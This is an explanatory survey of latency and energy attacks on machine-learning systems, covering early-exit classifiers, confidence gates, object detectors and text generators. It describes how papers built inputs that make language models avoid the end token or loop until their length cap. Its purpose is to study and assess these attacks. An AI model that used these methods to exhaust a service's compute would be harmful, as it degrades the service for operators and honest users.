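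Wald's test ends with probability one, even in the ambiguous case. Under Stein's lemma, which Coad cites, the chance of needing more than n samples falls at least geometrically as n grows. For the ambiguous case at 5 percent, about one run in a thousand takes more than 50 samples, again ignoring overshoot. The lemma doesn't apply if every observation adds exactly zero, because the total then never moves and the test never ends. A program that reran a plain classifier on the same picture until its confidence improved would also never end, because every run would produce the same scores. Neural networks that stop at a confidence threshold usually have a last layer or a last model, so they stop even if they never reach the threshold.

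### The halting problem and the step counter

Stein's lemma guarantees that one particular procedure ends, but no general method can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. This is the halting problem, and the proof goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936.

Suppose a program, Checker, could take any program and any input, always finish, and correctly return "stops" or "runs forever". A programmer could then write a second program, Contrary, which takes a program's text and uses Checker to find out whether that program stops when its input is its own text. If Checker returns "stops", Contrary loops forever, and if Checker returns "runs forever", Contrary stops. When Contrary runs on its own text, it does the opposite of whatever Checker returns, so Checker is wrong and can't exist as described.

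The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but people can still prove that many individual programs, including plain classifiers, stop. The theorem also does not strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is finite. A machine with 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. If it runs without outside input for more steps than that, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. In principle, one could therefore find out whether a program stops by waiting, but the wait would be impractically long even for this tiny machine.

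The theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from stopping a program. A step counter can end any program after, say, a million instructions, even if nobody can predict the program's behaviour. But as with a reply cut off at a token limit, the count doesn't show whether the interrupted program would ever have finished.

An operator can therefore always set a time limit, but the program then can't give a correct, confident answer on every input. Suppose it must tell a mean of 0.49 from a mean of 0.51, with the same unit variance and 5 percent error rates. A fixed-length test needs about 27,000 samples. For 0.499 and 0.501 it needs about 2.7 million, and the number keeps growing as the gap shrinks. For any time limit, some pair of means is therefore too close to separate in time. A program that reaches the limit on such a pair has to guess, report that it doesn't know, or use some other fallback.

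## Which classifiers and detectors do more work on some inputs than on others?

Some classifiers stop early when their confidence is high, or pass the input to a larger model when it is low, so they do more work on inputs they classify with low confidence. Object detectors, which find and label several things in one image, do more work when an image seems to contain many objects. An attacker can alter an image to lower a classifier's confidence or make a detector find objects that aren't there. The extra work is limited because an image passes through each layer only once, the larger model runs only once per image, and a detector proposes a limited number of objects. When many users share the same hardware, delays can grow much more than the work does.

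### Early exits

An early-exit network has small extra classifiers, called exits, attached to some of its intermediate layers. Each exit uses the values computed so far to assign a probability to every label. If the highest probability passes a threshold, the software returns that label and skips the remaining layers. With a threshold of 0.9, a typical photograph of a dog might score 0.97 at the first exit and skip the rest of the network. A blurred one might score 0.45, 0.60 and 0.71 at three successive exits and continue to the last layer, where the software returns the most probable label whatever its score.

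Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, tested whether an attacker could stop ordinary pictures from exiting a network early. They added exits to three standard image classifiers (14 each for VGG-16 and MobileNet, 27 for ResNet-56) and also attacked MSDNet, which was designed for early exits and had six. The pictures came from CIFAR-10 and from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. In the main tests, they set the exit thresholds to save as much computation as possible while losing no more than 5 percent of the network's best accuracy.

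They measured the savings with a score called efficacy. To calculate it, they plotted the share of pictures that had already left the network against the share of the full computation spent, and took the area under the curve. The score is close to 1 if almost every picture leaves at once, and 0 if every picture goes to the end. It follows from this definition that

average computation per picture ≈ (1 − efficacy) × computation of the full network

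If half the pictures exit after 20 percent of the computation and the other half use all of it, the average is 60 percent and the efficacy is 0.4.

### DeepSloth

Ordinary adversarial examples do not slow these networks much, and some speed them up. When Hong and colleagues used an existing attack that tries to make all the exits wrong, VGG-16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 10 percent, but its efficacy rose from 0.77 to 0.85. The exits gave wrong labels with high confidence, so the network stopped processing the images sooner. A meaningless image that a classifier labels with 99 percent confidence could take little computation for the same reason.

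Hong and colleagues therefore changed the goal of the attack. Their version, DeepSloth, aims to make every exit assign the same probability to every label, which is 0.1 each when there are ten labels. A picture that produces this even split fails both of the usual tests for exiting, because the highest probability is as low as possible and the entropy is as high as possible. The attack starts with an ordinary picture and uses the model's internals to find small pixel changes that bring all the exits closer to the even split. It repeats this step, never changing a pixel by more than 3 percent of the brightness range.

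The table gives the results for three of the networks. The increase in computation comes from the formula above.

| Network and pictures | Efficacy, before and after | Increase in average computation | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSDNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.89 → 0.06 | 8.5-fold | 85% → 17% |
| MobileNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.83 → 0.01 | 5.8-fold | 87% → 12% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.77 → 0.01 | 4.3-fold | 88% → 13% |
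| MSDNet, Tiny ImageNet | 0.64 → 0.06 | 2.6-fold | 55% → 7% |
| MobileNet, Tiny ImageNet | 0.42 → 0.02 | 1.7-fold | 57% → 6% |
| VGG-16, Tiny ImageNet | 0.39 → 0.00 | 1.6-fold | 57% → 2% |

The attack removed 90 to 100 percent of the efficacy in every case, but the increase in computation ranged from 1.6-fold to 8.5-fold. The increase varied almost entirely because some networks had been saving more computation than others before the attack. MSDNet normally used about 11 percent of its full computation on CIFAR-10, so no input could make it use more than about 9 times that average.

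An operator who checks accuracy would notice a fall from 88 to 13 percent, but the attacker can avoid such a large drop by aiming for a split that slightly favours the correct label. With this change, VGG-16 kept 81 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its efficacy was still only 0.02.

The abstract of *A Panda?* also reports that DeepSloth "amplifies the latency by 1.5–5×". This ratio compares the delay the attack adds with the roughly 2 milliseconds the attacker spends altering each picture on a powerful GPU, not with the normal delay. In the scenario tested, a small device runs MSDNet up to its first exit and sends any picture that doesn't stop there to a cloud server, a round trip of about 11 milliseconds. Normally the device sends 5 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures and 67 percent of Tiny ImageNet pictures, so the average delay is 0.5 milliseconds for CIFAR-10 and 7.4 for Tiny ImageNet. Under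 attack it sends nearly all of them, and both averages rise to about 11 milliseconds. That is about 20 times the normal delay for CIFAR-10 and 1.5 times for Tiny ImageNet.

That comparison matters because altering a picture takes more computation than classifying it, so an attacker who only wanted to waste the victim's processor time would use more of their own. The attack is worthwhile if it causes slow transmissions, as in the cloud scenario, or if the attacker can prepare one alteration and add it to many pictures. Hong and colleagues tried such a universal alteration, but it reduced efficacy by only 3 to 21 percent, compared with at most about 3 percent for random noise.

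Attackers who did not know the target network also had less success. On CIFAR-10, pictures prepared on MSDNet lowered VGG-16's efficacy from 0.77 to 0.63, as did pictures prepared on a VGG-16 trained for a different set of labels. Pictures prepared on VGG-16 barely affected MSDNet, whose efficacy fell from 0.89 to 0.87.

Training the network on attacked pictures, a standard defence against adversarial examples, gave partial protection. It raised efficacy under DeepSloth from 0.01 to about 0.32. But on unaltered pictures, efficacy fell from 0.77 to between 0.53 and 0.61, so the early exits saved less computation, and accuracy fell from 89 to 72 percent.

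Some image models vary their work by discarding parts of the picture that seem unimportant, rather than by exiting early. The survey by Gu and colleagues describes an attack, DeSparsify, that makes these models keep everything, which raises their computation by 44 to 100 percent without changing the label. Neural ODEs have no fixed number of layers. Instead, a numerical solver takes as many steps as it needs to reach a chosen precision, and an attack called AntiNODE found inputs that took 335 percent longer to process than ordinary ones.

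### Early exits in language models

Language models that classify text, such as BERT, can also have early exits. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, an attack called SAME slowed early-exit versions of BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and DistilBERT by up to five times. WAFFLE, a method for auditing such models, found slow inputs for three early-exit mechanisms, with and without access to the model's internals. It also found universal triggers, which cause slowdowns without a new search for each input.

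Adversarial training failed against WAFFLE. Cleaning up the input first, for instance by running it through a conversational model, worked comparatively well. But running one on every input would probably take far more computation than the early exits save.

Attacks designed only to cause wrong labels also slow text models down, which is another difference from the image classifiers in *A Panda?*. The survey cites a study of early-exit BERT that traced slowdowns to the model's confidence rising and falling from layer to layer.

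### Confidence gates

A confidence gate applies the same idea to two separate models. A small model on a camera or phone classifies every picture, and the software sends those it classifies with low confidence to a larger model in a data centre. In *GateDrain*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) attacked EdgeBoost, a published system of this type that sorts small photographs into 100 classes. Its small model alone is right 74 percent of the time, and its large model 91 percent. Together they are right almost 90 percent of the time, with only 46 percent of pictures sent to the large model.

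EdgeBoost's gate uses the margin, the difference between the two highest probabilities, to decide whether to send a picture from the small model to the large one. Suppose a gate of this kind sends a picture on when the margin is below 0.2, and the small model gives three labels the probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The margin is 0.30, so the small model's answer stands. If an attacker changes the picture so that the probabilities become 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the first label still wins, but the margin is only 0.05 and the picture goes to the large model. The change would also push gates that use the highest probability or the entropy toward sending the picture on, because the highest probability falls from 0.60 to 0.40 and the entropy rises from 1.30 to 1.56 bits. EdgeBoost's real threshold is 0.72, so it would send both versions to the large model.

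GateDrain searches for pixel changes that push the margin below the threshold. In the main test on 1,000 pictures, with changes of at most 8 brightness levels out of 255, the share sent to the large model rose from 46.3 to 99.9 percent. A limit of one level was enough to send practically every picture. With random noise, the share reached 91 percent only at a limit of 16 levels. Separate attacks on gates that used the highest probability or the entropy sent at least 99.9 percent of pictures to the large model.

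The attack changed 66 percent of the small model's labels, though it did not need to, and reduced that model's accuracy from 73.1 to 28.8 percent. The large model corrected most of these errors, but the altered pictures also reduced its accuracy, from 90.6 to 82.4 percent in a test with a separately trained version. The gate's confidence values were fairly well calibrated on ordinary pictures, where they differed from the small model's actual accuracy by only about 2 percentage points on average.

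Attackers with less information still raised the share considerably:

| What the attacker could do | Share sent to the large model |
|---|---|
| No attack | 46.3% |
| Use the small model's internals | 99.9% |
| Prepare pictures on a similar model | 69.4% |
| See only where each picture went, with up to 30 random attempts | 88.5% |
| Add one fixed alteration to every picture | 78.8% (from 45.9% on a different test set) |

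It may be easy to tell from the timing which model processed a picture, since the small model takes 1.30 milliseconds and the large one takes 27.4. Gu and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could detect this difference over a real network.

Attackers who can choose their own pictures do not need to alter them. Almost half of the ordinary test pictures already go to the large model, and an attacker who knows which ones can send only those. If eight pictures are picked at random, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one goes to the large model. The gate cannot distinguish such an attack from honest use, because doubtful pictures from honest users go to the large model too.

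Cleaning the pictures first did not solve the problem. Gu and colleagues tried 12 settings of common methods, such as compression and blurring filters, and at least 99.8 percent of pictures still went to the large model once the attacker took the cleaning into account. The experiments were entirely digital, so they do not show whether the alterations would survive being photographed.

### The queue behind the gate

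The attack only about doubles the average computation. Every picture runs through the small model, and a share q of them also runs through the large one:

average time = 1.30 + q × 27.4 milliseconds

This gives 14.0 milliseconds when q is 0.463 and 28.7 milliseconds when q is 0.999. The large model limits how much the work can grow, as the full network does in an early-exit design. If the large model already handles 46 percent of pictures, sending it every picture multiplies its work by only about 2.2.

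Other users can suffer a much larger delay, because they share the large model with the attacker. At 27.4 milliseconds per picture, the large model can handle about 36.5 pictures a second. Suppose the whole system receives 50 requests a second. Ordinarily 46 percent of them, or 23 a second, go to the large model and use 63 percent of its capacity. If attackers send half of the 50 requests, all 25 of theirs reach the large model, along with 11.5 from honest users. The total of 36.5 a second uses the model's full capacity.

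Waiting times climb steeply as a server approaches that point, because requests arrive irregularly and it has less and less idle time in which to catch up. In a standard textbook model of a queue with unlimited room,

average wait = ρ ÷ (μ × (1 − ρ))

where μ is the number of requests the server can handle per second and ρ is the share of its capacity in use. With μ at 36.5, the average wait is 47 milliseconds at 63 percent of capacity, 364 at 93 percent and 2,700 at 99 percent.

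Gu and colleagues simulated the queue using processing times measured on a GPU. They reported that when half of all requests came from attackers, the p99 latency (the delay that 99 percent of requests stay within) rose from 166 to 1,737 milliseconds, a factor of 10.46, for honest users whose pictures went to the large model. Honest users whose pictures stayed with the small model had no extra delay.

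The delay stopped growing at about 1.7 seconds because the simulated system held at most 64 requests in its queue and rejected any that arrived when it was full. Sixty-four requests at 27.4 milliseconds each take 1,754 milliseconds, and the p99 latency levelled off at almost that value when attackers sent more than half of the requests. With room for 32 or 128 requests instead, the ratio ranged from about 5 to 20.

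The ratio also depends on how busy the system was before the attack. At 40 requests a second it was 2.66, and at 30 it was 1.60. Changing the timing of the requests, such as by sending them in batches, gave ratios between 2.26 and 12.8. The simulation used a single GPU that processed one picture at a time. A real service that grouped pictures together or added servers under load might behave differently, so the ratio of 10.46, found near full capacity, doesn't predict results under other conditions.

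GateDrain is new, and the survey by Gu and colleagues isn't independent confirmation of it, because Zonghua Gu of Hofstra University is the first author of both. The queue arithmetic is standard, though, and would apply to any service in which a lightweight model passes difficult cases to a shared model that uses much more compute.

### How detectors remove overlapping boxes

Unlike a plain classifier, an object detector draws a box around each object and labels it. Its neural network does a fixed amount of work and proposes a large, fixed number of candidate boxes, most of which contain only background. A single cat may have many good candidates, each slightly shifted. Most detectors use a procedure called non-maximum suppression (NMS) to keep one box per object.

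*Overload* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) divides NMS into four tasks: discarding low-confidence boxes, sorting the rest by confidence, measuring their overlap, and removing duplicates. The usual measure of overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels, one shifted sideways by 2, share 80 pixels and cover 120, so their overlap is 0.67. This exceeds a typical limit of 0.45, so the software treats them as the same object and keeps the one with the higher confidence.

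In the simplest version, the software takes the most confident box, compares it with all the others, deletes those that overlap too much, and repeats with the next box that remains. If 100 boxes surround one cat, the software makes 99 comparisons in the first round and deletes the other 99 boxes. If none of the 100 overlap, it deletes nothing and makes 4,950 comparisons, as many as for 100 colliding keys in a hash table.

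An attacker who wants to slow NMS therefore needs many boxes that pass the confidence test and overlap little. Researchers call these phantom boxes because they surround objects that aren't there. A confusing picture doesn't necessarily slow NMS, because if the network has low confidence in every candidate, the first step discards them all and NMS does almost no work.

### Phantom boxes

Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022), in *Phantom Sponges*, designed a single alteration that an attacker can add to many pictures. It raises the confidence of background candidates, shrinks their boxes so that more fit without overlapping, and is meant to preserve the real detections so that nobody notices. Overload instead makes a new alteration for each picture and concentrates the false candidates where there are few objects. The survey by Gu and colleagues reports that Overload made a single image take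 up to ten times as long to process.

Overload's effect depends on the hardware. *Overload* notes that NMS takes a negligible part of the total time on ordinary pictures when run on a powerful GPU, so researchers had paid it little attention. It can take a significant part on the small processors in cameras, robots and vehicles.

Xia, Gao and Shi (2026), in *Investigating Stealthy Latency Attacks Against Camera-Based Object Detection Systems*, compared these attacks with their own, Groundswell, on a desktop GPU. They found that in car-camera images, a central band covering 30 percent of the image contains over 71 percent of the objects, since the top is mostly sky and the bottom mostly road. Groundswell therefore leaves a middle band untouched and fills the top and bottom with phantom objects. A wider band preserves more real detections but leaves less room for phantoms.

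They tested small versions of three generations of YOLO, a widely used family of detectors. The last column of the table shows how many of the objects detected in the original pictures were still detected in the altered ones.

| Detector | Pictures | Boxes left to compare | Total time | Objects still found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | Unaltered | 101 | 15.2 ms | 100% |
| YOLOv5 | Groundswell, strongest | 19,000 | 41.4 ms | 18.1% |
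| YOLOv5 | Groundswell, stealthiest | 13,000 | 24.0 ms | 64.3% |
| YOLOv5 | Phantom Sponges, strongest | 18,900 | 39.8 ms | 18% |
| YOLOv5 | Phantom Sponges, stealthiest | 13,300 | 24.9 ms | 62.9% |
| YOLOv5 | Overload | 15,400 | 31.0 ms | 4.5% |
| YOLOv8 | Unaltered | 52 | 12.8 ms | 100% |
| YOLOv8 | Groundswell, strongest | 6,400 | 18.2 ms | 21.2% |
| YOLOv11 | Unaltered | 50 | 15.3 ms | 100% |
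| YOLOv11 | Groundswell, strongest | 7,500 | 20.9 ms | 8.7% |

On YOLOv5, the strongest version of Groundswell increased the number of boxes 188-fold. If none of them overlapped, the number of comparisons would rise about 36,000-fold, from about 5,000 to 180 million. But the time for NMS rose only 18-fold, from 1.7 to 30.7 milliseconds, partly because a GPU can make many comparisons at once. The total time rose only 2.7-fold because the neural network's work did not change. The paper's text gives larger increases, of more than 300-fold in boxes and about 250 percent in time, but its table doesn't support them.

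The newer detectors slowed much less because they propose fewer candidates. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, YOLOv5 passes at most about 25,000 candidates to NMS and YOLOv8 about 8,000. Groundswell had already turned most of these candidates into phantoms, so a better attack could add only a little more work.

Xia and colleagues compare processing times under attack with a limit of 30 milliseconds, which they give for highly automated driving. On YOLOv5, only the attacks that hid most of the real objects exceeded it. The stealthier versions took about 24 or 25 milliseconds, and on the newer detectors even the strongest attacks stayed below 21. A car that misses four-fifths of the objects around it has a serious problem even without a delay. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024), which proposes a defence, also reports that latency attacks on detectors reduce accuracy as well as speed.

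Xia and colleagues suggest that an attacker could put the alteration on a sticker over the camera lens or project it in front of the car, but their tests were digital. *Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception*, by Muller, Song and colleagues, presents DetStorm, an attack designed for use with a projector. According to the survey, DetStorm increased the number of detected objects by 506 percent on average and caused delays of up to 8.1 seconds.

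### The EVADE evaluation

*Latency NMS Attacks* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2025) tested whether these results hold outside the original experiments, using a framework called EVADE. It concluded that in realistic settings the attacks have "very limited negative effects". According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, EVADE covered the four attacks whose code was public: Phantom Sponges, a later version of it, Overload, and Daedalus, an older attack designed to flood a detector with false objects. The tests used 15 YOLO models, seven types of hardware, three image datasets and three defences.

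None of the attacks worked on a version or size of YOLO other than the one they were prepared for. The universal alterations of Phantom Sponges and its successor also stopped working on pictures from a different collection, even when both collections showed road scenes. The attacks still worked after the same model was converted to other file formats, and Overload also worked on a model that used less precise numbers to save computation.

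An attacker therefore has to know exactly which detector the victim runs. Xia and colleagues consider this realistic because many operators use models that anyone can download. A company that trains its own detector would be harder to attack. The survey also describes a newer method that EVADE did not cover. It produced phantom objects on several detectors and on Google's commercial image service without requiring knowledge of the models. Its designers counted objects but did not measure the delay on the victim's hardware.

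EVADE's timing results are partly calculated. Monteuuis and colleagues measured how long NMS took on each type of hardware for different numbers of artificial boxes, and compared these times with limits of 100 to 500 milliseconds. No attack could produce enough boxes to exceed those limits when NMS ran on a GPU. On an ordinary processor, attacks on YOLOv5 could make NMS take up to 2 seconds, but attacks on YOLOv8 stayed below 500 milliseconds because it produces fewer candidate boxes.

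These figures are compatible with Groundswell's, because a total of 41.4 milliseconds misses a 30-millisecond deadline but is well within a 100-millisecond one. Much of the disagreement over whether the attacks matter is therefore about what deadlines and hardware real systems have.

In EVADE, each of the three defences removed all four attacks' effect on the number of boxes that came out of NMS. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the time NMS takes depends on the number of boxes that go in. The standard software passes all the confident candidates to NMS, then cuts the results to a maximum, normally 300. Lowering this maximum to 10 reduced the final count under attack from between 152 and 300 boxes to between 6 and 8, close to the 5 for ordinary pictures. NMS had already done all its comparisons by then, so the lower count doesn't show that the detector ran any faster.

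The maximum does protect the software that receives the boxes, such as a tracker that follows objects across video frames. But a tracker can still accumulate phantoms over many frames, which the SlowTrack attack exploits. Trackers are also vulnerable when the detector doesn't use NMS. In one test cited by the survey, phantom boxes changed the running time of such detectors by no more than 1 percent but slowed the trackers that used their output.

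EVADE is independent of the four attacks it tested, but two of its three authors, Monteuuis and Petit of Qualcomm, also co-wrote DetStorm. EVADE left out DetStorm because that attack's code was not public, and argued that it shares the weaknesses of Phantom Sponges. Nobody has yet checked that argument by experiment, so EVADE neither confirms nor refutes DetStorm's delay of 8.1 seconds.

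## Can a model that writes text be kept from stopping?

A model that writes text can be kept from stopping, though usually only until its reply reaches a length cap. The model ends a reply on its own only by producing the end-of-sequence token. An attacker can craft an input that makes this token very unlikely or that makes the model keep repeating itself. Some models get stuck repeating themselves even without an attacker. Because the cap limits the reply's length, a reported amplification factor depends partly on the cap the operator chose. A language model used as a classifier has the same weakness if it writes an analysis before its verdict, but not if it outputs only a label.

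### The chance of stopping at each step

At each step, a text generator gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, including the end-of-sequence token. In greedy decoding, the software always picks the most probable token. In sampling, it draws one at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a low temperature, the software nearly always picks the most probable token.

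Suppose the end-of-sequence token has the same probability p at every step. The average reply is then 1/p tokens long, which is 50 tokens when p is 0.02 and 5,000 when p is 0.0002. With a cap of N tokens, the formula becomes

average length = (1 − (1 − p)^N) ÷ p

A cap of 1,024 tokens barely changes the 50-token average, but it lowers the 5,000-token average to about 926, and 81 percent of those replies reach the cap. With the cap, a hundredfold fall in p therefore makes the average reply only 18.5 times as long.

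In real models, p is close to zero in the middle of a sentence and rises once the answer is complete, so an attack has to keep it low at every point after that. For a reply to reach 4,096 tokens nine times out of ten, p has to average less than about 1 in 39,000.

Softmax never produces a probability of exactly zero, so if the end token's probability p stays constant, sampling eventually stops. Greedy decoding has no such guarantee because it always picks the most probable token. An end token with a probability of 40 percent never appears if another token always has 50. Sampling also loses the guarantee if the software discards improbable tokens before the draw, a common practice, because the end token may be among them.

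### One changed character

*NMTSloth* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2022) attacked three public translation models with very small changes to ordinary sentences. The method uses the model's internals to find the words that most affect the end-of-sequence probability, tries small alterations to them, and keeps the one that gives the longest output. The table shows the average increase in generation steps.

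| Translator | Cap | Random typing errors | One chosen character | One chosen token | Three chosen tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki-NLP | 512 | +19% | +564% | +2,698% | +3,918% |
| T5 | 200 | +2% | +169% | +307% | +329% |
| AllenAI | 200 | +0.4% | +35% | +25% | +57% |

The abstract reports that a single change increased processing time by 85 to 3,153 percent, but the full results include smaller effects, such as a 27 percent slowdown of the AllenAI model from one changed character. Harmful changes can look just like typing errors, but random typing errors had little effect, so users will rarely cause a long output by accident. In one example, adding a letter to a German sentence raised the translation time from 0.876 to 20.382 seconds. On a phone, translating an altered sentence 300 times used 30 percent of the battery, compared with less than 1 percent for the original.

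The caps explain part of the difference between the models. Changing three tokens made the Helsinki-NLP model take about 40 times as many steps. Since it could take at most 512, its ordinary outputs can't have averaged more than about 13 tokens. On T5, changing three tokens had no more effect than changing two, as one would expect if the outputs had already reached the cap of 200.

Large caps were normal at the time. Of the 1,455 public translation models that Chen and colleagues examined, 1,370 had a cap between 500 and 600 tokens, and none of the configuration files they collected set a time limit. They argue that a small cap is impractical because it would cut off ordinary translations. In a collection of United Nations documents, for example, half of the Russian translations from Chinese were longer than 42 tokens. But the longest translation they list for any of five language pairs was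 180 tokens long. A cap of 200 would have left all of these translations intact and reduced the possible damage by more than half, although other kinds of text may contain longer sentences.

In *LLMEffiChecker*, Feng, Han and colleagues (2022) extended the work to text generators in general. Most of the 20,543 public models they examined had caps above 300 tokens, and the caps of the ten most downloaded ranged from 50 to 4,096. Changing one character or token raised the average response time of the nine models they attacked by 325 to 3,244 percent.

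### Prompts that suppress the end of the reply

Small alterations work less well on newer chat models, which tolerate typing errors better. Dong, Zhang and colleagues tried them on the chat model Vicuna in *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble On* (2025), and the average reply length fell slightly, from 313 tokens to 273. Their own method, Engorgio, constructs an entire prompt that reads as nonsense and is normally 32 tokens long. It searches for a prompt that makes the end-of-sequence token less likely at every position in the reply, because nobody can predict where the token would otherwise appear. Gu and colleagues report that constructing one for LLaMA-7B takes about 165 seconds on a high-end GPU, after which the attacker can reuse it.

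In the main tests, which used a temperature of 0.1 for chat models, between 60 and 100 percent of the replies to these prompts reached the cap. When Dong and colleagues raised the temperature to 0.7, the share fell from 98 to 33 percent on StableLM and from 90 to 24 percent on Samantha. At these settings, most replies were either very short or close to the cap. A single unexpected token early on can turn the reply into a brief statement that the model doesn't understand the request.

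Even without an attack, a base model, which has learned to continue text but has had no further training to answer requests, often has no clear point at which to stop. The base model LLaMA-2-7B ran to a cap of 1,024 tokens on 69 percent of ordinary prompts, compared with between 0 and 6 percent for the chat models.

### Why repetition reinforces itself

Attackers can also get a long reply by making the model repeat itself. A language model predicts each token from the text so far. Text that has repeated a phrase several times often keeps repeating it, so the model gives the next token of the phrase a high probability. When the software picks that token, it adds to the repetition and raises the probability again.

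In *LoopLLM*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect using entropy, which is low when one next token is much more probable than the others. Repeated passages in the user's message did not lower the entropy of a chat model's reply, because well-trained chat models tend to disregard them. A few repetitions in the reply itself lowered it quickly. Once the repeated tokens became the most probable, their probability rose almost continuously with each repetition and then levelled off.

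Whether such a loop can last forever depends on how the chance of leaving it changes. If the chance stays constant, every loop eventually breaks, though it may take a long time. At 1 in 100 per token, only about one loop in 23,000 lasts 1,000 tokens, while at 1 in 10,000, about 90 percent do. If the chance keeps shrinking fast enough, some loops never break. With chances of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on at successive tokens, half of them would go on forever. The levelling-off that Li and colleagues observed suggests that with sampling, a small chance of escape remains. Under greedy decoding, there may be none. If the model reads only a fixed number of recent tokens and exactly the same stretch recurs, everything after it will repeat too, and without a cap the output would never end.

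LoopLLM searches for an addition to an ordinary prompt that makes the model repeat a pattern in its reply. Its more effective form, which repeats a single token, produced replies that averaged more than 90 percent of the length cap on eight of twelve open models and 70 to 83 percent on the other four.

The abstract contrasts "over 90%" of the maximum length with 20 percent for earlier methods, but the 20 percent is roughly the share of prompts on which the stronger earlier method, LLMEffiChecker, reached the cap. Its replies averaged between 18 and 69 percent of the cap. Li and colleagues counted a prompt as successful if more than two of its sixteen trials reached the cap. LoopLLM still did better on both measures. Engorgio reached the cap on no more than 10 percent of prompts in these tests, perhaps because its designers meant it mainly for plain text completion. Chat software wraps each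 message in a fixed format, and without that format Engorgio succeeded on 74 and 82 percent of prompts on the two models tested.

Prompts prepared on open models also affected two commercial models, both from before 2026. With a cap of 2,048 tokens, the best version of the attack succeeded on 43 percent of prompts sent to DeepSeek-V3 and 37 percent of those sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Replies averaged 2.7 and 2.0 times their usual length, respectively.

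Software can catch the simplest loops by stopping generation when the same token appears too many times in a row. On the model Llama3-8B, this cut the success rate of single-token loops from 93 to 14 percent. The rate for loops of a five-token phrase, which never repeat a token twice in a row, fell only from 79 to 76 percent.

### Loops with no attacker

Ordinary questions can also make a model repeat itself. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) examined reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate reasoning before their answer. All the models tested looped at low temperatures, and smaller models looped more than larger ones in the same family. Models trained to imitate a larger model's output looped far more than the larger model did. For most models, harder problems from a US mathematics competition caused more looping.

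The explanation given there is that a model makes small errors that are similar from one step to the next, and low-temperature decoding amplifies them. Suppose that whenever a model finishes checking a calculation, it assigns a probability of 0.52 to checking again and 0.48 to moving on. With sampling, it moves on after about two checks on average. Greedy decoding always picks the more likely option, so the model keeps checking and never moves on. The study demonstrated the mechanism in an artificial task of finding routes through a network, and found similar patterns in the output of real reasoning models.

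A higher temperature helps a model leave such a loop, but it did not consistently weaken the LoopLLM attack. On the model GLM4-9B, the attack succeeded on 68 percent of prompts under greedy decoding, 84 percent at a temperature of 0.6 and 61 percent at 1.2. Li and colleagues suggest that under greedy decoding, a slightly more probable token can be chosen every time, which keeps the repetition from starting. In their account, some randomness lets the repetition start but too much breaks it up.

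In the tests, between 0 and 4 percent of each of the twelve open models' replies to ordinary prompts reached the cap, and some of those may simply have been long answers.

### The cap sets the factor

However well an attack works, the cap puts an upper limit on the amplification factor, measured in tokens:

largest possible factor = cap ÷ ordinary length

The table compares this limit with the factors that LoopLLM and Engorgio reached. Engorgio's lengths include the prompt, which makes little difference.

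| Model | Attack | Cap | Ordinary length | Largest possible factor | Factor reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-1B | LoopLLM | 1,024 | 294 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Llama2-7B | LoopLLM | 2,048 | 309 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Llama3-8B | LoopLLM | 4,096 | 353 | 11.6 | 11.0 |
| Llama2-13B | LoopLLM | 8,192 | 298 | 27.5 | 25.0 |
| LLaMA-2-7B (base) | Engorgio | 1,024 | 819 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Samantha | Engorgio | 1,024 | 232 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
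| Samantha | Engorgio | 4,096 | 314 | 13.1 | 12.6 |

LoopLLM reached more than 90 percent of the cap on both Llama2-13B and Llama3-1B, although its factor was seven times as large on Llama2-13B. The two rows for Samantha are a cleaner comparison because the model and the attack are the same. Raising the cap from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens tripled the factor. Dong and colleagues report that Engorgio made replies roughly 2 to 13 times as long, and the upper end comes from this one chat model with the larger cap. With a cap of 1,024, the largest factor on any chat model in their main results was 5.7. Every attacked reply from the base model reached the cap, but its factor is the lowest in the table because its ordinary replies were already close to the cap.

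Gu and colleagues treat such factors as depending on the deployment as much as on the attack. The share of replies that reach the cap is more useful for comparing attacks, while an operator needs the absolute number of tokens.

The limit caps the number of tokens, which limits time only approximately. Each new token takes somewhat more work as the text grows, because the model refers back to all of it, so a reply ten times as long can take more than ten times as long to generate. Time can also grow less than the number of tokens. In an attack on models that answer questions about video, the number of tokens rose more than 205-fold and the delay more than 15-fold, according to the survey by Gu and colleagues. This may be because processing the video takes much of the time for a short answer, and that time doesn't grow with the length of the answer.

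### Images, sound and poisoned training

The attack can also come as an image. *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images* (2024) describes an attack called Verbose Images, which alters a picture so that a model describing it writes far more than usual. Gu and colleagues report that it made four models' descriptions 7.87 times as long on average for one standard collection of photographs and 8.56 times as long for another. The increase in time ranged from about twofold for one model, InstructBLIP, to 24-fold for another.

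A later study, *LingoLoop Attack* (2025), tested Verbose Images again on InstructBLIP. The average description grew 3.9-fold on the first collection (from 86 to 332 tokens) and 6.2-fold on the second (from 73 to 452), while the time taken rose 3.6-fold and 6-fold. Random noise had almost no effect on length, so the increase came from the specific changes to the pictures. *Energy-Latency Manipulation of Multi-modal Large Language Models via Verbose Samples* (2024) found that pictures altered for one model also lengthen the output of others, though by less. Speech systems that generate their output token by token have the same weakness. Gu and colleagues cite small changes to recordings that slowed speech recognition by up to 40 times.

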